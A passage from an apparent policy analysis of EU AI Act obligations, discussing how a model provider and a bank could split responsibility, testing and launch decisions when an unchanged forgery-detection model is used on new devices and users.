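The third row is the worst outcome for security, because both companies could believe the other was responsible. The firm would cite its instructions, while the bank would cite the firm's duty to analyse foreseeable misuse. A regulator could penalise the bank for ignoring the instructions, but only after the launch, and perhaps after the first fraud.

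The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 25, and the Omnibus added Article 26. A worked example in those guidelines of an unchanged model in a new environment would resolve much of this uncertainty. Until then, the two companies can resolve it in their contract. The bank could agree to notify the firm before changing the devices, the users, the number of attempts or the clerk's role. The firm could agree to supply its test forgeries and enough access to repeat the branch test on phones. The contract could also name which company pays for the test and who can stop the launch.
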